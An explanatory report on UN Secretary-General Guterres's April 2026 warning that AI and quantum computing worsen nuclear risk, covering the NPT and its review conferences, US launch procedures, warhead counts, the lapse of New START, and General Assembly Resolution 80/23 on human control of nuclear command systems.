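# Guterres's April 2026 warning that AI and quantum computing worsen the nuclear threat

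## What Guterres said, and the treaty he said it to

On 27 April 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing are making the threat from nuclear weapons worse. He was speaking in New York at the eleventh Review Conference of a 1968 agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Most states have renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty, and five states that have them promised to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty's 191 parties normally meet every five years to review how it is working and try to agree on a document setting out what to do next. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without agreeing on a document.

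AI is software that does work normally requiring human judgement, such as recognising patterns, predicting outcomes or writing text. Most current systems learn to do this from data. A quantum computer stores information in quantum states that can combine 0 and 1. This should let it solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary computer, including breaking much of today's encryption.

### The speech

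Only a few lines of the speech concern technology. Guterres began *Secretary-General's remarks to the Eleventh Review Conference of the Parties* with signs that arms control is failing, including rising warhead numbers, talk of new nuclear tests and $2.7 trillion in yearly military spending. He then asked the delegates for two things.

One of Guterres's requests was that governments keep the promises they had already made under the treaty, without conditions or delay. Specifically, he wanted a firmer norm against nuclear testing, agreement on measures to prevent nuclear war, and stronger oversight by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

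His other request was that the conference "lay the groundwork for the Treaty to evolve", and his warning about technology was part of it. Guterres said that "the nuclear threat is compounded by new dangers from rapidly evolving technologies" and gave AI and quantum computing as examples. He said the treaty "must grapple with the nexus between nuclear weapons and new technologies", ensure that, for as long as nuclear weapons exist, "humanity never cedes control over their use", and help more countries share in the benefits of nuclear science.

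The argument is thin because Guterres did not explain how AI or quantum computing adds to the nuclear danger. He also put the two in a single phrase, although one might add to the danger in a way the other does not. He proposed no wording for the conference's document, no new agreement and no deadline. This left the delegations a lot to work out, though an opening address normally sets a theme and leaves the drafting to them.

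The sentence on control does not mention AI. Listeners had to infer the connection from the lines just before it, as the UN's own news service did. In *As warheads proliferate, decades old nuclear weapons treaty must evolve*, Lennon tied the remark to concern about the growing use of AI in military conflicts. Lennon also paraphrased Guterres as speaking of human control over the weapons, when he spoke of control over their use. The slip is small for a news story, but the two phrases could lead to different rules. Control over use might cover only the decision to fire, while control over the weapons could also cover much of the machinery surrounding that decision.

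### The bargain of 1968

In 1946 the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to outlaw nuclear weapons and put nuclear energy under international management. The plan failed, and by 1952 three states had the bomb, as the U.S. Delegation to the 2010 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Review Conference recounted in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). The negotiators of the NPT in the 1960s settled for the less ambitious goal of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

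The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) has eleven short articles. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

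Diplomats sort the bargain between these classes into three pillars:

- Non-proliferation. The five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them (Article I). The rest promise not to acquire them (Article II) and to accept IAEA safeguards, the checks that civilian nuclear material is not going into bombs (Article III).
- Peaceful use. All parties keep what Article IV calls an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy, and those able to help others develop it should do so.
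- Disarmament. Under Article VI each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the arms race at an early date and to bring about nuclear disarmament.

According to the United Nations, Article VI is the only binding commitment to disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states in any multilateral treaty. It is much weaker than the non-nuclear states' commitments because it only requires negotiation and sets no deadline or number of warheads. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, points out that the treaty has no provisions for verifying disarmament, whereas the IAEA's board has found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements. Non-nuclear states have complained about this imbalance at successive Review Conferences.

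The treaty uses the word "control" in a different sense from Guterres. In Article I the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and in Article II the other parties promise not to receive either. Both articles are about weapons passing from one holder to another. No article deals with how a nuclear-weapon state detects an attack, makes a decision or sends an order to its own forces, which is where AI would be used.

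Nearly every state has joined the NPT, but four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside it or act as if they were. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined (nor did South Sudan, which has no nuclear weapons). North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) still counts it among the 191 parties because the legality of the withdrawal is disputed. A rule on AI that the NPT parties agreed among themselves would not constrain these four states.

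### What a Review Conference can and cannot do

A Review Conference cannot amend the treaty. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board. A majority that meets the same conditions must then ratify the amendment before it enters into force, and it binds only the states that ratify it. If by "evolve" Guterres meant amending the treaty, any one of the five nuclear-weapon states could block it.

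The parties can agree on a document that interprets the treaty, reviews their record and commits them to further steps. MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, a brief from an Indian defence research institute, describes a four-week process in which a general debate is followed by negotiations in three Main Committees, roughly one for each pillar of the treaty. The committee chairs draft reports, and the conference president assembles a final document from them. The document's force is political, and governments can abandon it. Before the 2005 conference, the United States distanced itself from disarmament commitments it had accepted in 2000.

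In practice, review conferences decide by consensus, which MP-IDSA notes gives every state an effective veto. The draft rules for 2026, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), are looser. They ask delegates to make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance. If delegates still disagree, the president must defer the vote for 48 hours and keep trying, after which a two-thirds majority can decide. Delegations avoid using this power because a disarmament text passed over the objections of Russia or the United States would lack the assent of the governments whose policies it was meant to change.

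The parties avoid voting even when a vote would be easy. On the opening day, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and others objected to Iran's nomination as a vice-president of the conference. A simple majority could have settled the election, but Lennon reports that nobody called a vote and the objectors formally dissociated themselves from the decision instead.

The record before 2026, by MP-IDSA's count, is five successes in ten attempts.

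| Year | Outcome agreed? | Main circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | Cooperation between the superpowers |
| 1980 | No | Cold War tension and a dispute over disarmament |
| 1985 | Yes | The president got delegates to "agree to disagree" |
| 1990 | No | Disarmament and stalled talks on a test ban |
| 1995 | Yes | Parties extended the treaty indefinitely |
| 2000 | Yes | "13 Practical Steps" towards disarmament |
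| 2005 | No | Iraq War; US retreat from earlier commitments |
| 2010 | Yes | 64-point Action Plan |
| 2015 | No | Dispute over a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | No | Russian objection to language connected with the war in Ukraine |

Two of the successes were partial. In 1995 the parties agreed on three decisions and a resolution on the Middle East, but not on a joint assessment of how the treaty had worked. In 2010 they agreed on the Action Plan, but a note in the Final Document says that its review of past performance is the president's own responsibility (reproduced in the James Martin Center's *Previous Conferences*, 2026). That plan remains the last substantive outcome of any Review Conference. The parties also agreed on nothing of substance at the three preparatory meetings for 2026, held from 2023 to 2025, so Guterres was asking for something new from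 a body that had been unable to restate its old commitments for 16 years.

### From warning to launch

"Control over their use" might cover the people, sensors, computers and communication links involved in using a nuclear weapon, which are together called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the two demands on such a system as "always/never". It must always carry out a launch that the president orders, even during an attack, and it must never allow one by accident or without that order. Measures that help meet one demand tend to make the other harder to meet.

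The American system is the best documented. It comprises some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, by an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for the US Congress. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King’s Weapons*, follows what would happen if missiles were on their way to the United States:

1. Sensors detect the launch. Infrared satellites see the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can pick up long-range missiles in mid-flight, about ten minutes after launch.
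2. Analysts assess it. Warning teams at the joint US-Canadian aerospace command (NORAD) and at US Strategic Command report how confident they are that the attack is real. They compare sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that one kind of fault is less likely to fool both.
3. Officers tell the country's leaders. A conference call normally grows from the bottom up, adding more senior people until it reaches the president. In a massive surprise attack the officers in charge would probably bring in the president immediately.
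4. The president decides, alone. Advisers can brief and object, but nobody else's approval is necessary. The president can pick from a book of prepared strike options, ask for a new one if time allows, or wait.
5. An authenticated order goes out. The president proves his or her identity with a code from a plastic card, and the Pentagon's command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. Sending it takes about a minute.
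6. Crews act. They check the codes in the message against codes in a locked safe, then unlock the missiles and turn their keys. Five two-person crews oversee each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and "votes" from two crews are enough to fire them. Those missiles can leave within two minutes of the order, submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can call them back.

Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. It cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the warning, review the options and choose. The Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes an estimate of "at most twelve" minutes.

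According to Knight-Boyle's figures, if the president waits for radars to confirm what the satellites saw, that takes about ten of the 30 minutes. Sending the order and launching the land-based missiles takes about three more. That leaves about 17 minutes to assess the attack, reach and brief the president, and decide how to respond. For a submarine launch close to the coast, the same calculation leaves almost no time, although radars might detect a nearer missile sooner.

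These limits apply only if a president wants to fire before the incoming warheads land. American submarines at sea might well survive an attack, and bombers can take off early in a crisis, so the president could wait out the strike and retaliate later. The Congressional Research Service describes two views of the option to launch promptly. Some analysts say it increases the risk of starting a war by mistake. Others say that nothing forces a president to use it, and that being able to either launch promptly or wait strengthens deterrence. The ten-minute figure applies to a prompt launch under the worst conditions, not to every nuclear crisis.

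Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe Russia's nuclear command system as similarly vast and old, China's as simpler and easier to equip with new technology, and those of India and Pakistan as more centralised, with a committee in charge.

The United States already uses software at most of these steps. Saltini and colleagues, who relied on open sources because much of the system is secret, describe programs that sort sensor data and automatically raise an alert when a signal crosses a set threshold. Others calculate where missiles will land, track the readiness of nuclear forces, show commanders their options and the consequences, and write the launch message once a person has made the decision. Most of this software is very different from a modern chatbot. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command,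 Control & Communications*, explain that missile warning relies on rule-based programs, and that planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning people can predict and check.

Newer tools have begun to appear in supporting roles. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, a NORAD program that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, which was previously held in separate systems. The president still makes the decision and officers still turn the keys, but both depend on information that software has already filtered. Saltini and colleagues expect more advanced AI to be used mainly for warning and decision support, the steps just before the president's decision, and secondarily for updating target lists.

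## The decline of nuclear arms control behind the warning

Guterres said AI and quantum computing compound an existing threat, so his warning depends on the signs of failing arms control he gave at the start of his speech. He pointed to warheads, tests and military spending, and said that arms control was "dying" and that some governments were openly considering acquiring nuclear weapons. Most of these claims are accurate, but the spending figure was a year out of date, and the claim about warheads is true only of the weapons that armed forces could use, not of the world's total.

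### Spending and warheads

Guterres said that military spending had "soared to $2.7 trillion last year". That was the 2024 figure, according to a UN report published by UNODA. On the day of the speech, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) put spending for 2025 at $2.887 trillion, up 2.9 per cent after inflation, so Guterres understated the sum. Total military spending is also weak evidence about nuclear weapons, since it covers everything that armed forces buy. US spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mainly because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine, according to SIPRI's fact sheet.

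Guterres also said that the number of warheads was rising for the first time in decades. Whether that is true depends on which ones you count. A country's total inventory includes retired warheads that are waiting for dismantlement. Its military stockpile leaves those out. Deployed warheads are the part of the stockpile on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, give these estimates for January of each year:

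| Country | Deployed, 2026 | Stockpile, 2025 | Stockpile, 2026 | Total inventory, 2025 | Total inventory, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,459 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,177 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 600 | 620 | 600 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 180 | 190 | 180 | 190 |
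| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,614 | 9,745 | 12,241 | 12,187 |

The total fell by 54 over the year, while the stockpile grew by 131 and deployed warheads by 100. Guterres was therefore right about usable weapons, but their number had risen every year since 2017, when it reached a low of 9,272, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Before 2017, the world had been cutting its arsenals since 1986, when it had about 70,300 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' running count, *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), places most of the cuts in the 1990s.

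Much of the latest year's increase of 131 warheads reflects a revised estimate. Russia accounts for 91 of them, and Kristensen and Korda attribute the Russian change largely to their own reassessment of how many short-range warheads Russia has. China, India and North Korea account for the other 40. The two standard sources do not independently confirm each other, because largely the same researchers produce both. As a partly separate check, the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads in its stockpile, somewhat more than Kristensen and Korda's estimate.

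The total will probably start rising too. Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while other countries add new ones, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). China's arsenal is growing fastest, though even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile.

How quickly China could fire may matter more than how many warheads it has. The US Department of Defense believes that China is preparing for launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before an incoming strike lands, and that its satellites can get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. China's leaders would then have minutes to decide whether to fire, as an American president might. This evidence comes mostly from a rival government. Kristensen and Korda also note that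 in November 2025 China restated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

### The end of the US-Russian treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their nuclear forces after talks in Helsinki and Vienna in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles so that neither side would need ever more missiles to get through the other's defences. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller adversaries such as North Korea. It now plans a far larger system, Golden Dome, estimated to cost $1.2 trillion.

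The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. Since then, Russia has fired its intermediate-range Oreshnik missile at Ukraine with conventional warheads and moved some of the missiles to Belarus. The United States has sent ground-launched Tomahawk missiles to Japan for exercises.

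That left New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic (roughly, long-range) warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A bomber counted as one warhead however many weapons it could carry, which is one reason independent estimates of deployed warheads could exceed 1,550 without either side breaking the treaty. New START did not limit stored warheads or short-range weapons, of which Russia has about 1,800.

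The treaty also let the two sides check on each other. Twice a year they exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their missiles and bombers, and they notified each other of changes in between. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could pick a missile and count the warheads on it, which is much easier to check than what software does. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, said the inspections helped US intelligence understand the structure of Russia's forces and helped Russia learn about American forces in the same way.

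These checks stopped long before the limits expired. Both countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to keep to its numerical limits. *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) describes the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data. Its declaration of March 2023 listed 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, a US group that supports such treaties.

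In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a deal. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported informal understanding as a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Federation of American Scientists cautioned in *The Aftermath* that neither president had approved the reported arrangement and that it was unclear whether it included any verification. Africanews (2026) reported that negotiators meeting in the United Arab Emirates that week agreed that new talks should begin quickly. But six months later Russia and the United States were not talking about arms control at all, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026).

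Nothing had replaced New START by December 2026. The United States and Russia could now each deploy more warheads without building new missiles. The United States has 400 land-based missiles that carry one warhead each. Half of these missiles could carry up to three, and the country has another 400 warheads for them in storage. To stay within the treaty's limits, Russia also put fewer warheads on its missiles than they could hold.

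If anything, "dying" was an understatement for the limits on the United States and Russia, which own 86 per cent of the world's warheads, because those limits had already ended. Other parts of arms control, including the NPT and IAEA inspections, remained in force.

### Testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) ("A treaty untested by time") reported that the treaty had 179 ratifications by September 2026. The United States and China have signed but never ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. The major powers have relied on voluntary moratoriums since the 1990s. The United States last tested in 1992, and North Korea is the only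 country known to have tested this century, most recently in 2017.

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. His meaning was unclear, and his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The administration has since alleged specifically that China carried out a nuclear test explosion in 2020.

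Such a charge is hard to settle because a country can muffle a test. Setting off a small device in a large underground cavity, a technique known as decoupling, sends much less of the shock into the surrounding rock, so distant seismometers pick up a weaker signal. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that used ordinary explosives to imitate a muffled test, so that the United States could learn to spot real ones. The experiment shows that the United States takes the possibility seriously, and it may also mean that American detection methods still leave room for doubt.

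American and Chinese officials quietly discussed the accusation on the sidelines of international meetings during 2026. In August the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any new test could set off a series of others. She still spoke of a resumption of testing as a possibility, according to Lederer (2026) in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Guterres was right that testing was "back on the table", because governments were threatening to test but had not openly done so.

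### Who wants the bomb

Guterres said that some governments were "openly mulling the acquisition" of nuclear weapons, but he did not name them. Much of the recent evidence concerns countries that want to be protected by another country's weapons. Polish officials have said they would like to host American nuclear weapons, and Finland and Sweden have signalled that they might accept them in wartime. NATO already keeps American nuclear bombs at European bases for allied aircraft to carry in a war. The United States retains custody of the bombs, so NATO governments do not regard hosting them as acquiring nuclear weapons under the NPT. Many other states dispute this.

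France is offering a European alternative. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which France could temporarily send nuclear-capable aircraft to allied countries. He also ordered more warheads and said that France would no longer disclose how many it has. His reasons included Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's build-up, according to the Arms Control Association's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* (2026). By June ten countries, including Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom, were discussing the idea with France or planning to. The policy could either discourage or encourage proliferation. A French guarantee might persuade Poland or Sweden that it needs no bomb of its own, but it also shows other countries that rich and well-defended countries want nuclear protection.

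The attacks on Iran gave governments a more direct reason to consider acquiring nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, then went to war with Iran in 2026. Iran is a member of the NPT and has no nuclear weapons, while Israel has them and is not a member. A government could conclude that a country without nuclear weapons is easier to attack. In SIPRI's yearbook announcement, its director, Karim Haggag, said that influential people, including some world leaders, were recommending nuclear weapons as insurance against attack.

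The attacks on Iran can also be read as evidence that coming close to a bomb is dangerous. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before the Israeli campaign began, and the attackers said they were stopping Iran from getting a bomb. Having a bomb does not guarantee safety either. In May 2025 India bombed Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, although Pakistan has about 170 warheads.

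*Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) described the Iran war as having turned into a stand-off by November 2026, with rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz. The Review Conference ultimately failed because of disagreement over the war and Iran's nuclear programme.

### Competing explanations

The US government blames China and Russia for the decline of arms control. When New START expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that "it's impossible to do something that doesn't include China", according to PBS. American officials argue that China's build-up is inconsistent with its disarmament duty under Article VI, and they also point to Russia's conduct under the INF Treaty and New START. Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026) reported that Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee,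 said New START came from "a bygone era", and that support was growing in Congress for a replacement that would also cover Russia's new types of weapon. If the United States must deter two large nuclear powers at once, a treaty that binds only one of them is less useful to it than it was in 2010.

Russia says the United States withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties and then rejected a simple offer to keep the last limits in place. Russian officials also say that serious talks are impossible while relations are so bad. After the Review Conference, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the conditions for a strategic dialogue were "currently fundamentally lacking" (Arms Control Association, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, 2026).

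China's government says the countries with the most weapons should cut first. Its forces are "not at all on the same scale" as theirs, the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said in February. Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's director-general for disarmament, rejected an American proposal for multilateral talks in April as an attempt "to shift the responsibility for nuclear disarmament to other countries". China has 620 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia. That gap is a reason to oppose equal limits, but a much weaker reason to refuse to talk or to publish warhead numbers.

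Many non-nuclear states accuse all five nuclear-weapon states of breaking the disarmament promises they made in the 1968 treaty. UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) quotes the complaint that it is "simply wrong" to expect other countries to go on renouncing the bomb while those promises go unmet. Kristensen and colleagues lend this some support, finding that every nuclear-armed state is modernising its forces and appears to plan on keeping them indefinitely. Non-nuclear states are divided, however. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts 42 countries that are giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their defence, and most of those have none of their own.

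Washington left the ABM Treaty almost two decades before China's new missile silos came to light, so China's build-up cannot explain how the decline began, though it largely explains why Washington let New START lapse. Moscow has a good case about the final months, when it offered to keep the limits and Trump declined. But Moscow leaves out its own part in ending the inspections. Without them, each side would have had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to check the other's compliance.

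### Talks since the expiry

Trump has said repeatedly that he wants "denuclearization", and he raised it with President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. He reported "a very positive response" but no commitments. The last formal US-Chinese meeting on nuclear arms control had been in November 2023. China then declined to continue the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States had broken off its strategic dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

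Arms control efforts picked up somewhat in the autumn. Trump called for three-way talks during Xi's state visit to the United States in September, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that US-Russian talks were "long overdue", according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pressing for each country to let the other visit some of its nuclear sites. Such visits would be a modest step, but China has never accepted anything like the inspections under New START.

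On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They also repeated the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons in return for China halting its build-up, which he called "a hard thing" to do.

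Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the promise useful but "woefully insufficient" in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), because the same three countries, with France and the United Kingdom, have had a forum for nuclear discussions since 2010 and it has produced no arms control. He wants all five to freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. Putin himself said the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons, which set no date for the dialogue to begin, place no limits on warheads and do not mention AI.

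## The case for an international rule of human control

The three leaders who met in Shenzhen left AI out of their declaration, but most governments had already asked for a rule on it. On 1 December 2025, 118 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to demand that people keep control of the systems that command nuclear weapons. Mexico has been the most prominent advocate. Its allies include much of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly African, Asian and Latin American states, and the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans the weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined the TPNW or voted for the demand.

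### Why national policy might not be enough

A war between two nuclear-armed states could kill people in countries that had no part in it, because fallout crosses borders and smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests on other continents. In October 2025, South Africa told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was "unjustifiable" for the majority of states, which have renounced nuclear weapons, to bear the consequences of their use. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reported the remark in its newsletter, *First Committee Monitor vol 23 no 4*. If faulty software could help start such a war, every country has an interest in how the nine nuclear-armed governments use that software.

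That gives other states a claim to be heard, but it also applies to targeting plans and alert levels. It does not show that AI needs its own rule. Mozambique gave a reason for one in the same debate: "Most of today's safeguards predate the age of algorithmic warfare." The existing safeguards were designed for a system in which people read the warning data and pass on the orders.

Supporters also argue that national policies are too easy to change. Any of the nine governments could hand more of the work to machines without asking or telling anyone. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 and, after a change of president, against a similar one in 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). American diplomats said the new text risked "creating a global governance regime". The votes show how quickly a government's position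 on military AI can reverse, though they did not change who can launch a nuclear weapon.

Governments sometimes abandon treaties, as the United States did with the ABM and INF treaties. Both treaties required six months' notice, which at least gave other countries a warning. A binding rule on human control could also require notice. Governments can ignore a General Assembly resolution without withdrawing from anything, so it provides no such warning.

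The third argument is that a shared rule would reassure rivals. Suppose two hostile states each suspect that the other lets software judge whether an attack is under way. Each has to fear a mistake by the other's software as well as a decision by its leaders, and each has a reason to speed up its own response, perhaps by automating more of it. That makes the other side more nervous. If both believed that people remained in charge on the other side, they would have less reason to speed up their responses.

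Braulio Fausto, a disarmament diplomat at Mexico's UN mission, said in November 2026 that governments already have to interpret each other's intentions, and that with AI they must also keep track of complex systems whose outputs depend on the available data and the context. Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that Fausto also accepted that AI might identify threats more accurately. The case for a rule therefore does not depend on AI being useless in nuclear command.

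The reassurance argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on each side believing the other. A promise that nobody can check mostly reassures governments that already trust one another, and those governments are unlikely to fight a nuclear war with each other. On the other hand, the promise should be easy to make. The United States, China, France and the United Kingdom have all said that they keep people in control, so a joint written rule would require little change from them unless it covered more of the system than their own promises do.

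### Guterres's demand since 2023

Guterres had been making this demand for years before the Review Conference. In 2023 he called for talks on the link between nuclear weapons and technologies such as AI, and a United Nations press release quotes him as saying that people must always be "in control of and responsible for" every decision to use the weapons. The word "responsible", which was missing from the equivalent line in April 2026, means that someone must also answer for the decision. A person who merely approves whatever a machine recommends might not meet this requirement.

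On 24 September 2025, Guterres told a Security Council session on AI that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". Two days later, the UN marked its annual day for the elimination of nuclear weapons. In a speech for the occasion, delivered by his senior aide Courtenay Rattray, Guterres called the nuclear threat "accelerating and evolving" (*Secretary-General's remarks at the Plenary Meeting on the International Day*, 2025). Rattray said nuclear-armed states must ensure that humans, not AI-driven systems, control nuclear warfare, according to Global Issues' *Intensifying threat looms large as UN highlights the world’s growing nuclear arsenals* (2025).

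Guterres raised AI again in his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September 2026, and called for curbs on it, according to CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). He was much more specific about nuclear weapons at the Security Council on 24 November. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said that integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications would be "a recipe for catastrophe", and that the decision to use nuclear weapons "must rest with human beings alone".

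Those two statements differ in scope. Taken literally, the first is an objection to any AI in nuclear command, including programs that only sort sensor data. The second would allow AI almost everywhere, as long as a person makes the final choice. In the same speech Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but Xinhua reports no matching proposal for nuclear command. His demand has become more explicit since 2023 but still has no legal form, and his term ends on 31 December 2026.

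### What Resolution 80/23 asks for

The member states' version is more detailed. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico submitted the draft resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, in October 2025, and countries including Bolivia and Brazil added their names. All six original sponsors are parties to the TPNW. Two have directly experienced the effects of other countries' nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union tested in Kazakhstan and Britain and the United States tested in what is now Kiribati. Klare describes the resolution as the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command.

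The UN General Assembly adopted the final text as Resolution 80/23, which opens with nine paragraphs of preamble. In the first three, the Assembly places the subject within disarmament. It says that only eliminating nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them, recalls a 1978 appeal to prevent nuclear war, and adds that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament. In the fourth, it notes the spread of AI through armed forces.

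According to the fifth and sixth paragraphs, AI could weaken human control, distort the information leaders see and leave them less time to act, especially when they are deciding whether to launch. AI systems can also malfunction, absorb biases from their training data, be hacked or "hallucinate", producing false output that looks sound. The sponsors warn that either kind of problem could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use.

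The next two paragraphs take note of existing promises by China and the United States, and by France and the United Kingdom. The last says that AI might help to verify disarmament. Four operative paragraphs follow:

1. The Assembly "demands" that, until nuclear weapons are gone, people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI.
2. It "urges" nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies and doctrines affirming this and putting it into practice. The policies should also say that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. States should voluntarily tell relevant forums what they have done, as far as national security allows.
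3. It "stresses" the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and says that states should develop them in the UN's disarmament bodies, regional forums and "meetings of parties to relevant treaties".
4. It puts the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

The resolution calls for human control over nuclear command systems that contain AI, but does not ban AI from them. It covers far more than the decision to launch, since these systems also carry warnings, plans and orders. It does not define "control" or "oversight", so a government could claim to comply while changing a great deal.

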